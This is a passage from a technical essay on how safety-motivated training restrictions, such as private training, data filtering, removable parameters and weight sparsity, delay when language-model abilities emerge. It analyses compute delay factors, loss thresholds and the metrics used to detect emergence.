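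Sinha and colleagues do not give a delay factor at equal loss, but VaultGemma's training run shows how much compute the privacy guarantee requires. The model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That comes to 53 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly what GPT-3 took. A developer would normally expect far more than GPT-2's scores from that much compute. Du and colleagues saw gradual improvement from the start on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, so VaultGemma's scores on these tests are weak evidence about abilities that begin late.

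In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of privately trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 to 778 million parameters. With a fixed data set and a fixed privacy guarantee, extra compute sometimes hardly lowered the loss. One reason is that each step uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance, so a longer run needs more noise at each step. The penalty then acts like a higher floor on the loss, which the developer can lower only by collecting more data or accepting a weaker guarantee.

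The measured loss penalty also depends on how well the developer adapts to the restriction. For a given compute budget, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. McKenna and colleagues found that training with well-chosen settings reached comparable loss and privacy with 5 to 100 times less compute than training with their baseline settings. A comparison that added the noise but changed nothing else could greatly overstate the unavoidable penalty.

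Sinha and colleagues used a scaling law of this kind to predict VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. That is accurate enough for a penalty as large as VaultGemma's. But at a loss of 2.5 nats, a 1% error is 0.025 nats, more than twice the estimated penalty for putting biology in removable parameters.

The factors in the table are not all comparable, because some apply to general text and others to the subject the restriction targets.

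| Restriction | Model size | Penalty | Compute delay factor | Followed across scales? | Abrupt ability tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology in removable parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | About 0.01 nats on general text (estimate) | 1.05 on general text, about 100 on biology | No | No |
| Medical tokens removed (Rathi and Radford) | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Little change in scores outside medicine | Over 7,000 on medical text at the largest size | Yes, and the factor grows | Medical exams, at one size only |
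| Weight sparsity (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Higher loss on Python code | 100 to 1,000 | Partly | No |
| Private pretraining (Sinha and colleagues, McKenna and colleagues) | 1 billion, and 4.5 to 778 million | 11% instead of 40% on TriviaQA | Not measured at equal loss | Yes, in the BERT models | No |

### Delaying every ability or only some

A general penalty makes the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, so it delays useful and dangerous abilities alike, and enough extra compute restores both. If weight sparsity multiplies the compute needed for every ability by 100, a developer who uses 100 times the compute recovers the ability to write malware along with the ability to fix bugs. Developers therefore need another reason to accept such a penalty, such as being able to inspect the model or protect people's data.

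If the general penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss, it causes the longest delays for abilities that need the lowest loss, and there is no reason to expect all of those abilities to be dangerous.

A targeted restriction is meant to delay only dangerous abilities. With removable parameters, about 5% more compute makes up for the higher loss on general text, but the model's loss on biology is still equivalent to training with roughly 100 times less compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, general abilities are delayed by about 12 days and biology abilities by almost three years. Both figures assume that these factors hold at larger scale and that the loss on each kind of text determines when the corresponding abilities begin.

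However, the same model needs 1.6 times the compute on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, or 3 times with the broader filter, so some useful abilities in those fields would probably come later too. A dangerous ability may depend mostly on general skills such as planning or programming. A targeted restriction leaves those skills almost untouched, so it might hardly delay the ability.

Removable parameters have one advantage over filters in that the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion and offer it to vetted users, such as medical researchers. In the standard version, that copy is still weak at biology, where it needs about 7 times the compute. Shilov and colleagues also tried a version that lets biology text change more of the network. This reduced the factor before deletion to about 1.4 and hardly worsened performance on other text, but the factor on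 biology after deletion was only about 8 instead of 100.

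## When equal loss does not mean equal ability

The delay formula assumes that a restricted model gains an ability at the same pretraining loss as an unrestricted one. Experiments mostly support this assumption for models trained on the same text, even with very different architectures, but it often fails for models trained on different text. Exceptions also occur among models trained on the same text, especially in the recall of facts and when a restriction targets one internal structure.

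### How a shifted threshold changes the delay

Suppose a restriction adds a fixed δ to the loss, and the restricted model also has to reach a loss s nats lower than the unrestricted model before the ability begins. It gets there when K·C^(−γ) = g − δ − s, so the delay factor becomes

k = (1 − (δ + s)/g)^(−1/γ)

A shift in the threshold therefore has the same effect on k as a loss penalty of the same size. With the Chinchilla fit, a threshold of 1.90 nats and a penalty of 0.01 nats, k is 1.4. If the restricted model's threshold is also 0.05 nats lower, k rises to 8.9. If s is negative, the restricted model gains the ability at a higher loss, which shortens the delay.

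Developers can often measure a loss penalty to within a few hundredths of a nat, but nobody knows thresholds that precisely. Snell and colleagues predicted the losses at which four abilities begin with an error of at most 0.1 nats, which was a good result. In this example, a shift of 0.1 nats would raise k from 1.4 to about 120.

### Models that learn from the same text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of training change the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its task loss, the loss on the correct answers to a test. They used models with about 420 million parameters, either Llama, a transformer, or Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. They trained each model on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) or an uncopyrighted version of the Pile (a mixture of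 many sources). Counting smaller models and published models from other groups, they tested over 6,000 checkpoints on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

For each set-up they fitted a curve of the form

task loss = E_t + a·(L − E_v)^b

where L is the loss on validation text, E_v and E_t are the floors for that text and for the test, and a and b are constants. They then changed one part of the set-up, trained new models from scratch and checked whether these landed on the old curve. If they do, the change only affects how much compute a model needs to reach a given point on the curve, which is what the delay formula assumes.

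Switching between Llama and Mamba or changing the model size, learning rate, or context length barely moved the curve. The tokenizer had a minor effect when the researchers measured loss per byte. Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot. The table shows losses for the 420-million-parameter models after about 8 billion training tokens.

| Training text | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same corpus | Average loss on five corpora | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
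|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

On HellaSwag, the two architectures differ by at most 0.03 within each corpus. But on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a task loss 0.46 higher than the Mamba model with the same pretraining loss. Compared with a slightly smaller Mamba model, that Mamba model's pretraining loss is 0.08 lower and its ARC-Easy loss is 0.15 lower. At that rate, the Llama model would have to lower its pretraining loss by another quarter of a nat to catch up, which on the Chinchilla curve takes about four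 times the compute. This estimate is rough because it comes from single pairs of models. With the other two corpora, Llama does slightly better than Mamba on ARC-Easy. The main results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues are about averages over many tests, but a developer may care about just one test.

The effect of the corpus is larger and depends on the test. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same average loss, 3.63 and 3.61, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss is 1.07 lower on ARC-Easy and 0.07 higher on HellaSwag. The 2.9 gap on MMLU is probably misleading. MMLU answers are usually single letters, and a model that had learned only to reply with one of the four letters would have a loss of 1.39. If the researchers used that format, both models do worse than 1.39, and the gap may mostly reflect how familiar each model is with such questions.

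These curves do not show when an ability begins. They fit equally well when models never beat chance, as with Mamba on the harder version of ARC. To choose correctly, a model must give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, but the task loss depends only on the right answer's probability.

Lourie and colleagues checked the relation using accuracy instead of task loss. They compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the signals between layers, which clearly affected how easy the models were to train. On several tests, models of both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against pretraining loss. However, the largest models had only 134 million parameters, so the researchers had to choose tests on which such small models already do better than chance, which leaves out abilities that emerge late.

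### Which restrictions keep the text the same

So the premise of equal thresholds seems safer for a restriction on architecture or gradients than for one on data. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied only conventional designs and training methods, and safety restrictions are often unconventional. For instance, none of their models had mostly zero weights. They also point to two possible exceptions among ordinary methods. Some published models that share parameters between the input and output layers did not fit the curves, and another group found that gradually deepening a model by copying its layers changed how loss translates into accuracy.

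Private training may be another exception. It limits how much any single example can affect the model, so it probably interferes more with learning facts that appear in only a few documents than with learning grammar, which appears in every document. A private model and an ordinary one with equal average loss could then differ in what they know. The VaultGemma paper does not include that comparison.

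The removable parameters of Shilov and colleagues show that restricting gradients can also act like restricting data. The restricted model trains on the same articles as the unrestricted one, but the gradients from the biology content update parameters that the developer later deletes, so the premise fails by design.

The comparison of corpora shows that the training text can matter, but a data filter like that of Tice and colleagues changes the text much less than switching from C4 to the Pile does. Even a modest change can have some effect, though. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found slightly different curves for models trained on the Pile with and without its duplicate documents. This conflicts slightly with the single curve that Qin and colleagues found for repeated and paraphrased data, but the two groups measured loss and ability on different texts. I expect a filter to shift the threshold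 very little for abilities unrelated to the filtered topic, but average loss is a poor guide to abilities that depend on that topic.

### Experts, depth and the recall of facts

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Most of the mixture models had 8 to 64 experts (parallel subnetworks) in each layer, with two active per token. All models trained on about 63 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics.

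At equal validation loss, the mixture models did better on five tests of factual recall, including TriviaQA. The two types scored about the same on common-sense and mathematical reasoning. A model can lower its loss by memorising more or by reasoning better, and its architecture apparently affects how much of each it does.

Two artificial tasks help explain this. In one, models memorised a phone book. A mixture model that used 42 million parameters per token memorised more than a dense model with ten times as many, because the inactive experts also store entries. In the other, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network, and adding experts helped little. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that if a single-layer model is too narrow, it cannot work out whether two points are connected through a third, however many experts it has.

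These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Seven of that study's nine benchmarks are among the common-sense tests on which dense and mixture models also score about the same at equal loss. The study did not include any of the five recall tests.

Suppose a developer gives up experts to make a model easier to inspect. The dense model would have a higher loss for the same compute, and it would also need a lower loss to recall as many facts as a model with experts. Recall would therefore be delayed by more than the loss penalty suggests, and reasoning by about as much as it suggests. The size of the extra delay in recall is uncertain because Jelassi and colleagues averaged accuracy over several tests instead of looking for the point at which the ability appears. They also included the tests' own training questions in the general text, which may have favoured the models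 that memorise better.

Depth may also matter. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which narrow, deep transformers did better than wide, shallow ones with the same loss. A looped model gains depth without extra parameters by passing the text through the same layers several times. An early example is ALBERT, a version of the masked-word model BERT that uses one set of weights for all its layers. Liu, Xie and colleagues also cite a comparison in which ALBERT generalised better than BERT on an artificial reasoning task. If these results carry over to current language models, a limit on depth would delay reasoning by more than its loss penalty suggests, and a limit on the number of parameters might mainly delay recall.

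### Equal loss near the floor

Liu and colleagues also deliberately produced models with almost the same loss. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was close to that minimum. In one data set, whose sentences follow a random grammar, the minimum is 3.196 nats.

A model with 235 million parameters reached a loss of 3.204 with ordinary training. A second model of the same size, trained with an added objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206. To compare what the two had learned, the researchers froze both models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories in sentences. On one task, the classifier was right 89.9% of the time with the ordinary model and 83.1% with the other. On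 a harder task, the scores were 49.2% and 42.3%.

Models with equal loss also differed in ability without sabotage. Models kept getting better at downstream tasks after their loss had stopped falling. On the grammar data, all models above 9 million parameters had nearly the same loss, but accuracy increased with size from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues propose that flatness explains these differences. A model is flatter if its loss rises less when its parameters change slightly. They prove that, once a model is at the minimum loss, the randomness in training moves it towards flatter solutions, and in their experiments the flatter models did better.

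Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only near the minimum loss, and that large language models are far from that minimum. They add that such studies concern models trained further on a task, whereas in their own study they prompt a pretrained model directly.

I find the point about further training convincing. At the minimum loss, every model gives the correct probability to every possible word, so two such models would respond identically to a prompt that resembles the training text, however different they are inside. Training a classifier on a frozen model still counts as further training, because the classifier has to learn from labelled examples.

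The distance from the minimum loss is a weaker defence of the loss threshold. Far above the minimum, two models with the same average loss can make different errors, which leaves more room for their prompted abilities to differ. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study of artificial text in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones with similar loss. The better defence is the evidence that real models of different sizes follow the same curve, including those in the three long runs by Du and colleagues.

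These experiments therefore give little reason to doubt the delay formula for prompted models. They matter more for models that receive further training, especially when a restriction is designed to make a model hard to retrain for dangerous tasks. Such a restriction could have almost no loss penalty and still delay the abilities the model has after fine-tuning.

### Suppressing an attention structure

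The earlier evidence that abilities depend on attention patterns came mostly from supplying a missing pattern. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead suppressed an attention structure in BERT during training. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on words grammatically related to the current one, such as the noun that an adjective describes.

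This structure forms abruptly, and soon afterwards the model starts to do much better on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Each item in BLiMP is a pair of sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Both changes happen during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. To control the structure, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

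total loss = masked-word loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Attention structure | Masked-word loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
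| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

With lasting suppression, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability had a clear onset. The model still scored well above chance, so it evidently learned some grammar another way.

The model with the promoted structure has a loss 0.37 nats higher than that of the suppressed model, yet it scores 7 points higher on BLiMP. This suggests that the loss penalty of 0.25 nats, though large, does not account for the suppressed model's lower grammar score. No single loss threshold fits both models, although they have the same architecture and learned from the same text.

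Brief suppression instead made the structure form earlier and more strongly than in ordinary training. The final loss was only 0.02 nats lower, an advantage that faded with longer training, and the one-point gain on BLiMP is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention structure competes with another useful strategy, and that a model benefits from learning some of that other strategy first.

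The longer the penalty suppressed the structure, the later and weaker it formed. Beyond a certain point, it did not form properly even after the researchers removed the penalty. Results were worst when they removed the penalty while the model was adopting the alternative strategy, which it began doing at around 6,000 steps. The delay therefore depends on both how strong a restriction is and when it ends, and a model may not catch up if a developer lifts the restriction partway through training.

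The intervention may also have affected other parts of the model that are closely tied to this structure. Among 25 ordinary BERT models with different seeds, those with a stronger structure were not better at grammar, so its strength alone does not determine the ability. The experiment shows that a restriction can separate an ability from the average loss. But BERT is a small model that learns grammar early in training, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with abilities that large models learn late.

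### After reinforcement learning

Developers now measure many abilities only after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. None of the comparisons above includes this stage, so it is an open question for restricted models whether equal pretraining loss still means equal ability afterward. There are reasons to expect that reinforcement learning could either shorten or lengthen the delay.

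Further training could shorten the delay if it lets an ability begin at a higher pretraining loss, as Snell and colleagues found for fine-tuning on examples. With a threshold of 1.90 nats and a fixed penalty of 0.05, the delay factor is 5.9. If further training raises the threshold to 2.00 for both models, the factor falls to 3.1, but if it raises the threshold only for the unrestricted model, the factor rises to about 74. Such an asymmetry is possible, since Liu and colleagues found that models with equal loss did not benefit equally from further training.

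Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. Suppose a correct solution to a maths problem takes 200 tokens, and a restriction raises the loss on each token by 0.02 nats. The probability that the model writes that solution falls by a factor of e^4, or about 55. If no other solution existed, the restricted model would need about 55 times as many attempts for each success, and a developer with a limited number of attempts might never see one.

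In practice, most problems have many correct solutions, so if the restriction only makes the model less certain about wording, its success rate may hardly change. A penalty of 0.02 nats per token could therefore have almost no effect on reinforcement learning, or a severe one. Sampling many attempts from both pretrained models would show which is closer, as long as at least one of them sometimes succeeds.

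### The same penalty, spread out or concentrated

Two restrictions can have the same average penalty and cause very different delays. In an invented example, both raise the average loss by 0.01 nats. One adds 0.01 nats to the loss on every token, and the other adds 0.10 nats to the loss on only the tenth of tokens that an ability depends on. The ability begins when the loss on those tokens falls to 1.90 nats. Without a restriction, the loss on those tokens follows the Chinchilla curve, as it does for all the others.

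The table gives the delay for these two cases and two more. The third column assumes the penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss. The last column assumes the restriction multiplies the compute needed on the affected tokens by a constant, and that the developer measured the penalty in a small test where the loss was 1 nat above the floor.

| Share of tokens affected | Penalty on those tokens (nats) | Delay with a fixed addition | Delay with a constant compute factor |
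|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 67 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.00 | never | 90 |

A developer who looked only at the average loss would always predict the delay in the first row. That prediction is also wrong for abilities that do not need the affected tokens, which have no delay under the concentrated restrictions.

When a fixed amount is added to the loss on a tenth of the tokens, the restricted model needs 67 times the compute to gain the ability. By then, its loss is 1.80 nats on the other nine tenths and 1.81 on average. The threshold in average loss therefore seems to have dropped by 0.09 nats, from 1.90 to 1.81. Using this shift as s in the formula, with the penalty of 0.01, gives the same factor of 67. On the tokens that the ability needs, however, the loss at onset is 1.90 nats in both models, so the threshold on those tokens has not moved.

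## What smooth metrics show before an ability appears

Before an ability appears, restricted and unrestricted models get the same test score because both are guessing. A smooth proxy metric, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, may already differ between them. Some researchers argue that many abilities improve gradually all along, and that pass-or-fail scoring creates the apparent jump. If they are right, a restriction would slow a gradual improvement instead of postponing a sudden one. The restricted model would still need just as much extra compute to reach a given score, but a developer might be able to measure the delay in much smaller models.

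### How pass-or-fail scoring creates a jump

Wei and colleagues add to their definition of emergent abilities that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame much of this unpredictability on the choice of metric. In their model, the loss on each token falls smoothly as language models grow, but an arithmetic test gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the success rate on an answer of T tokens is

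success rate ≈ e^(−Tℓ)

where ℓ is the task loss per token. This is the product rule for tasks that combine several skills, with each token as a separate step.

An unrestricted model with a task loss of 0.01 nats per token gets each token right 99% of the time and a whole 200-token answer right 13.5% of the time. If a restriction adds another 0.01 nats per token, these figures fall to 98% and 1.8%. The model has lost most of its ability to get the whole answer right, but its log-probability per token has changed only from −0.01 to −0.02, and its errors per answer have only doubled, from about two to about four.

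To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the larger sizes. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. On a longer test, even the smallest model beat chance, so its apparent score of zero came from having too few questions.

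The researchers also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these claims used one of two metrics, which check whether the output exactly matches the target or whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That share partly depends on how many tasks use those metrics, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the metrics cause the jumps. The researchers ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where the models' accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared when they were scored with the Brier score, a squared-error measure. The researchers also created jumps deliberately in small image classifiers. These improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly.

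Schaeffer and colleagues say that some earlier claims of emergent abilities were mirages, but that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. BIG-Bench's tasks, metrics and model families form close to 90,000 combinations, so some will show a jump by chance.

### The same delay under every metric

If one loss determines every score, the choice of metric cannot change the compute delay factor. Let h(ℓ) be the score that a metric assigns to a model with task loss ℓ. For exact answers, h(ℓ) is e^(−Tℓ), and for the log-probability per token it is −ℓ. A model reaches a given score when its loss falls to the corresponding value of ℓ. The delay factor k is the compute the restricted model needs to reach that loss, divided by the compute the unrestricted model needs. For example, when T = 200, a loss of 0.01 nats corresponds to a success rate of 13.5%, so k is the same whichever of the two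 is used as the target.

The argument holds only if the score always rises as the loss falls and the same loss gives the same score in both models. Its conclusion follows from the 2023 paper's model, though the paper does not draw it.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The unrestricted model's task loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the restricted model needs ten times as much compute to reach the same loss. Each cell gives the unrestricted model's value first.

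| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss per token (nats) | Success on 10-token answers | Success on 200-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.04, 0.08 | 67%, 45% | 0.03%, 0.00001% |
| 10^23 | 0.02, 0.04 | 82%, 67% | 1.8%, 0.03% |
| 10^24 | 0.01, 0.02 | 90%, 82% | 13.5%, 1.8% |
| 10^25 | 0.005, 0.01 | 95%, 90% | 37%, 13.5% |
| 10^26 | 0.0025, 0.005 | 98%, 95% | 61%, 37% |

The restricted model is behind the unrestricted one by a factor of ten throughout. But as compute grows, the gap in their scores shrinks from 22 points to 2 on short answers and grows from almost nothing to 24 on long ones. Short answers alone would suggest that the restriction is becoming harmless, and long answers alone that it is getting worse.

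At 10^22 FLOP, both models would probably score zero on a test with 1,000 long questions, but their task losses already differ by a factor of two. A developer who also has an unrestricted run at 10^21 FLOP would find that its loss was 0.08 nats, the same as the restricted model's at 10^22 FLOP, and could conclude that the restricted model needs ten times the compute. The developer can therefore measure the delay long before the ability is useful, since the unrestricted model does not reach a success rate of 13.5% until 10^24 FLOP, and the restricted model does not reach it until 10^25 FLOP.

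A difference of 0.01 nats can correspond to a tenfold delay because the task loss on a short, definite answer can fall almost to zero. When the unrestricted model's task loss is only 0.01 nats, another 0.01 doubles it. If task loss fell as slowly as the excess pretraining loss in the Chinchilla fit, halving it again would take about 90 times the compute.

If the restriction adds a fixed amount to the loss, the delay grows as the loss falls. Two metrics give the same k at any one loss, but they may become informative at different losses. A developer who measures the delay on short answers at a high loss would therefore underestimate it for long answers, which the model gets right only at a lower loss.

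### Better guesses without better knowledge

On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Du and colleagues base their reply to the metric argument on this. They found that the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval improved even before the pretraining loss fell to the threshold. They argue that this improvement does not show any knowledge of the answers, though it might look like the gradual progress that accuracy hides.

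The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. A perfect answer gives the right option a probability of 1 and scores 0. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the four letters the same probabilities, and each letter is correct equally often. Its average score is then

Brier score = 1/2 + (p_A² + p_B² + p_C² + p_D²)

On four-choice questions, a model that always gives 25% to each letter gets a Brier score of 0.75, and one that always picks A with certainty gets 1.5, though both are right a quarter of the time. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without answering more questions correctly.

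Du and colleagues apply the same baseline to the LaMDA results. They suspect that the 2023 paper divided the Brier score by the number of options, which fits that paper's description of the two-option case. If so, a uniform guess would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks the paper plots, and only the largest model did better. The smooth curves would then show smaller models approaching the score of a uniform guess, while the ability would still appear only in the largest model.

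However, a Brier score above 0.75 does not prove that a model has no ability on the task. A model that always puts all its probability on one answer and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though its accuracy is above chance. On MMLU, accuracy was also at chance before the threshold, so the reply is convincing there.

A restriction could change a model's confidence without changing its ability. If the restricted model scores 1.1 on a smooth metric and the unrestricted one scores 0.9, while both have 25% accuracy, the difference may come only from confidence, in which case a delay calculated from it would be meaningless.

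The probability of the correct option can mislead in a similar way. A rise from 1% to 10% improves its log-probability by 2.3 nats, but if the probabilities of the three wrong options rise equally, the model has only learned to answer with one of the listed options. Du and colleagues point out that an earlier study argued for smooth improvement using the perplexity of correct options. In that study, the wrong options also became more probable during training, and the probabilities of correct and wrong options only separated towards the end.

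### The trouble with wrong answers

Schaeffer, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later found with Schoelkopf and other colleagues that the wrong options also explain much of why benchmark scores are hard to predict. Their 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traces how a multiple-choice score is calculated. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. Exponentiating this gives a probability, and dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the model's relative preference for the correct one. Accuracy records only whether the correct option ranked first.

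The researchers measured how well each of these quantities correlated with training compute across the models in a family, for every question in twelve benchmarks and for five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it preserves the order of the models. But when the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

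The largest drop therefore came from the comparison with wrong answers, before any pass-or-fail scoring. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not solve the problem because the Brier score includes the same comparison. This limits the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting.

A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 50%. Averaging over many questions does not remove this ambiguity, because each answer still depends on whether any wrong option has a higher probability than the right one. The study found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rose as compute increased, but at a given probability for the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

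The log-probability may therefore be predictable partly because it reflects learning that has little to do with the question. A model that has learned the vocabulary of chemistry will assign a higher probability to every option on a chemistry test, including the wrong ones. This improvement follows compute closely but cancels out when we compare the options.

The delay is then invariant only if a restriction doesn't change how probable right answers are relative to wrong ones. One filter for medical text might make every drug name less probable, which raises the task loss without affecting the model's choice between drugs. Another might remove only the passages that explain which drug treats which disease. Both filters could raise the task loss by the same amount, but only the second would delay the ability to answer correctly.

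A better smooth metric for these tests is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The model chooses correctly when this margin is positive, and the margin can grow for a long time before it reaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether researchers can extrapolate the probability of each wrong option reliably enough to predict when a model will switch to the right answer.

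### Answering with a letter or with text

The answer format can affect when an ability seems to begin. In an artificial task, OLMo-2 7B could choose the correct answer from four options long before it could write the exact answer. On MMLU, a researcher can list the four answers and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Scores should rise earlier with full texts, because the model doesn't need to connect an answer to its letter.

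Direct evidence for MMLU is harder to find. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two earlier studies that both tested models on MMLU and included models trained on the C4 corpus. Scores improved as loss fell in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the noise differed greatly. The studies differed in model architecture as well as task format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answering with a letter.

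The format is probably not the main reason MMLU scores start improving late, since the models that Du and colleagues trained improved from the start on RACE, which has a similar format. Scoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in both formats would show how much the format matters, without any new training.

An earlier rise with full texts would also not necessarily mean that the model can answer the question when asked directly. The model may assign a higher probability to the right text because that text is shorter or more naturally worded than the alternatives, which could raise the score above chance.

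Changing the answer format can also change the delay, because answering with a letter may require an extra skill, which would make the two formats different tasks with different loss thresholds. Suppose MMLU performance starts to improve at a loss of 2.30 nats with full answer texts and 2.10 with letters, and a restriction adds a fixed 0.05 nats. Under the Chinchilla fit, the restriction delays improvement by a factor of 1.7 with full texts and 2.3 with letters. This is consistent with invariance, which applies only to different measures of the same performance.

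### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that smoother metrics give too little information about the result people care about, such as whether a program passes its tests. They keep the pass-or-fail score and measure it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model retry the same problem until it has succeeded once or twice. If the second success comes on attempt 10,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 10,000. To limit computation, they stop at about 100,000 attempts.

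Repeated sampling also counts every solution that passes, while the log-probability of a reference answer covers only one. Most programming problems have many correct solutions, and a single solution can correspond to several sequences of tokens. A restricted model might therefore give the reference solution a lower probability only because it gives more probability to another correct one.

The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Some small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with size. The researchers derived a curve for it from the loss scaling law. If the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then

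success rate ≈ e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants. They fitted such curves to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rates of the largest. For problems that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the reference answer.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
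| Programming problems, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction is very close, but the last is 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, because the researchers increased the data in proportion to model size. A restriction could delay an ability by a much larger factor of compute.

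In the earlier example with 200-token answers, making 100,000 attempts at one question would detect the ability at roughly a fifth of the training compute needed to detect it with one attempt at each of 1,000 questions. At 10^22 FLOP, the unrestricted model would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. The restricted model would succeed about once in nine million, so PassUntil would probably stop before finding a success. The developer would learn that the restriction had a large effect but not how large. The task loss would give a clear measurement for both models, provided that the reference answer represents the ability well.

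PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random will succeed within a few attempts. It cannot show whether a model scoring 25% on MMLU, the level of chance, is making hidden progress, so the threshold that Du and colleagues report for MMLU remains untested by this method.

Some abilities remained unpredictable even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must infer an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a fit to small models would have underestimated the success rates of large ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

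The researchers prove that multi-step reasoning would not explain the acceleration, because if each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits progress and improvement slows down. They suggest that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task, and that as models grow, a fast-improving circuit eventually takes over from one that was better in small models. A combination of two circuits fitted the measurements better, but the researchers call their test superficial.

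If the explanation is right, the delay estimated from small models could be wrong even if the measurements were perfect. Suppose a restriction doesn't affect the first circuit but makes the second take ten times as much compute to form. Small models would have the same success rates with or without the restriction, because they rely on the first circuit. The difference would appear only in models large enough to use the second.

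### When scores do not follow the loss

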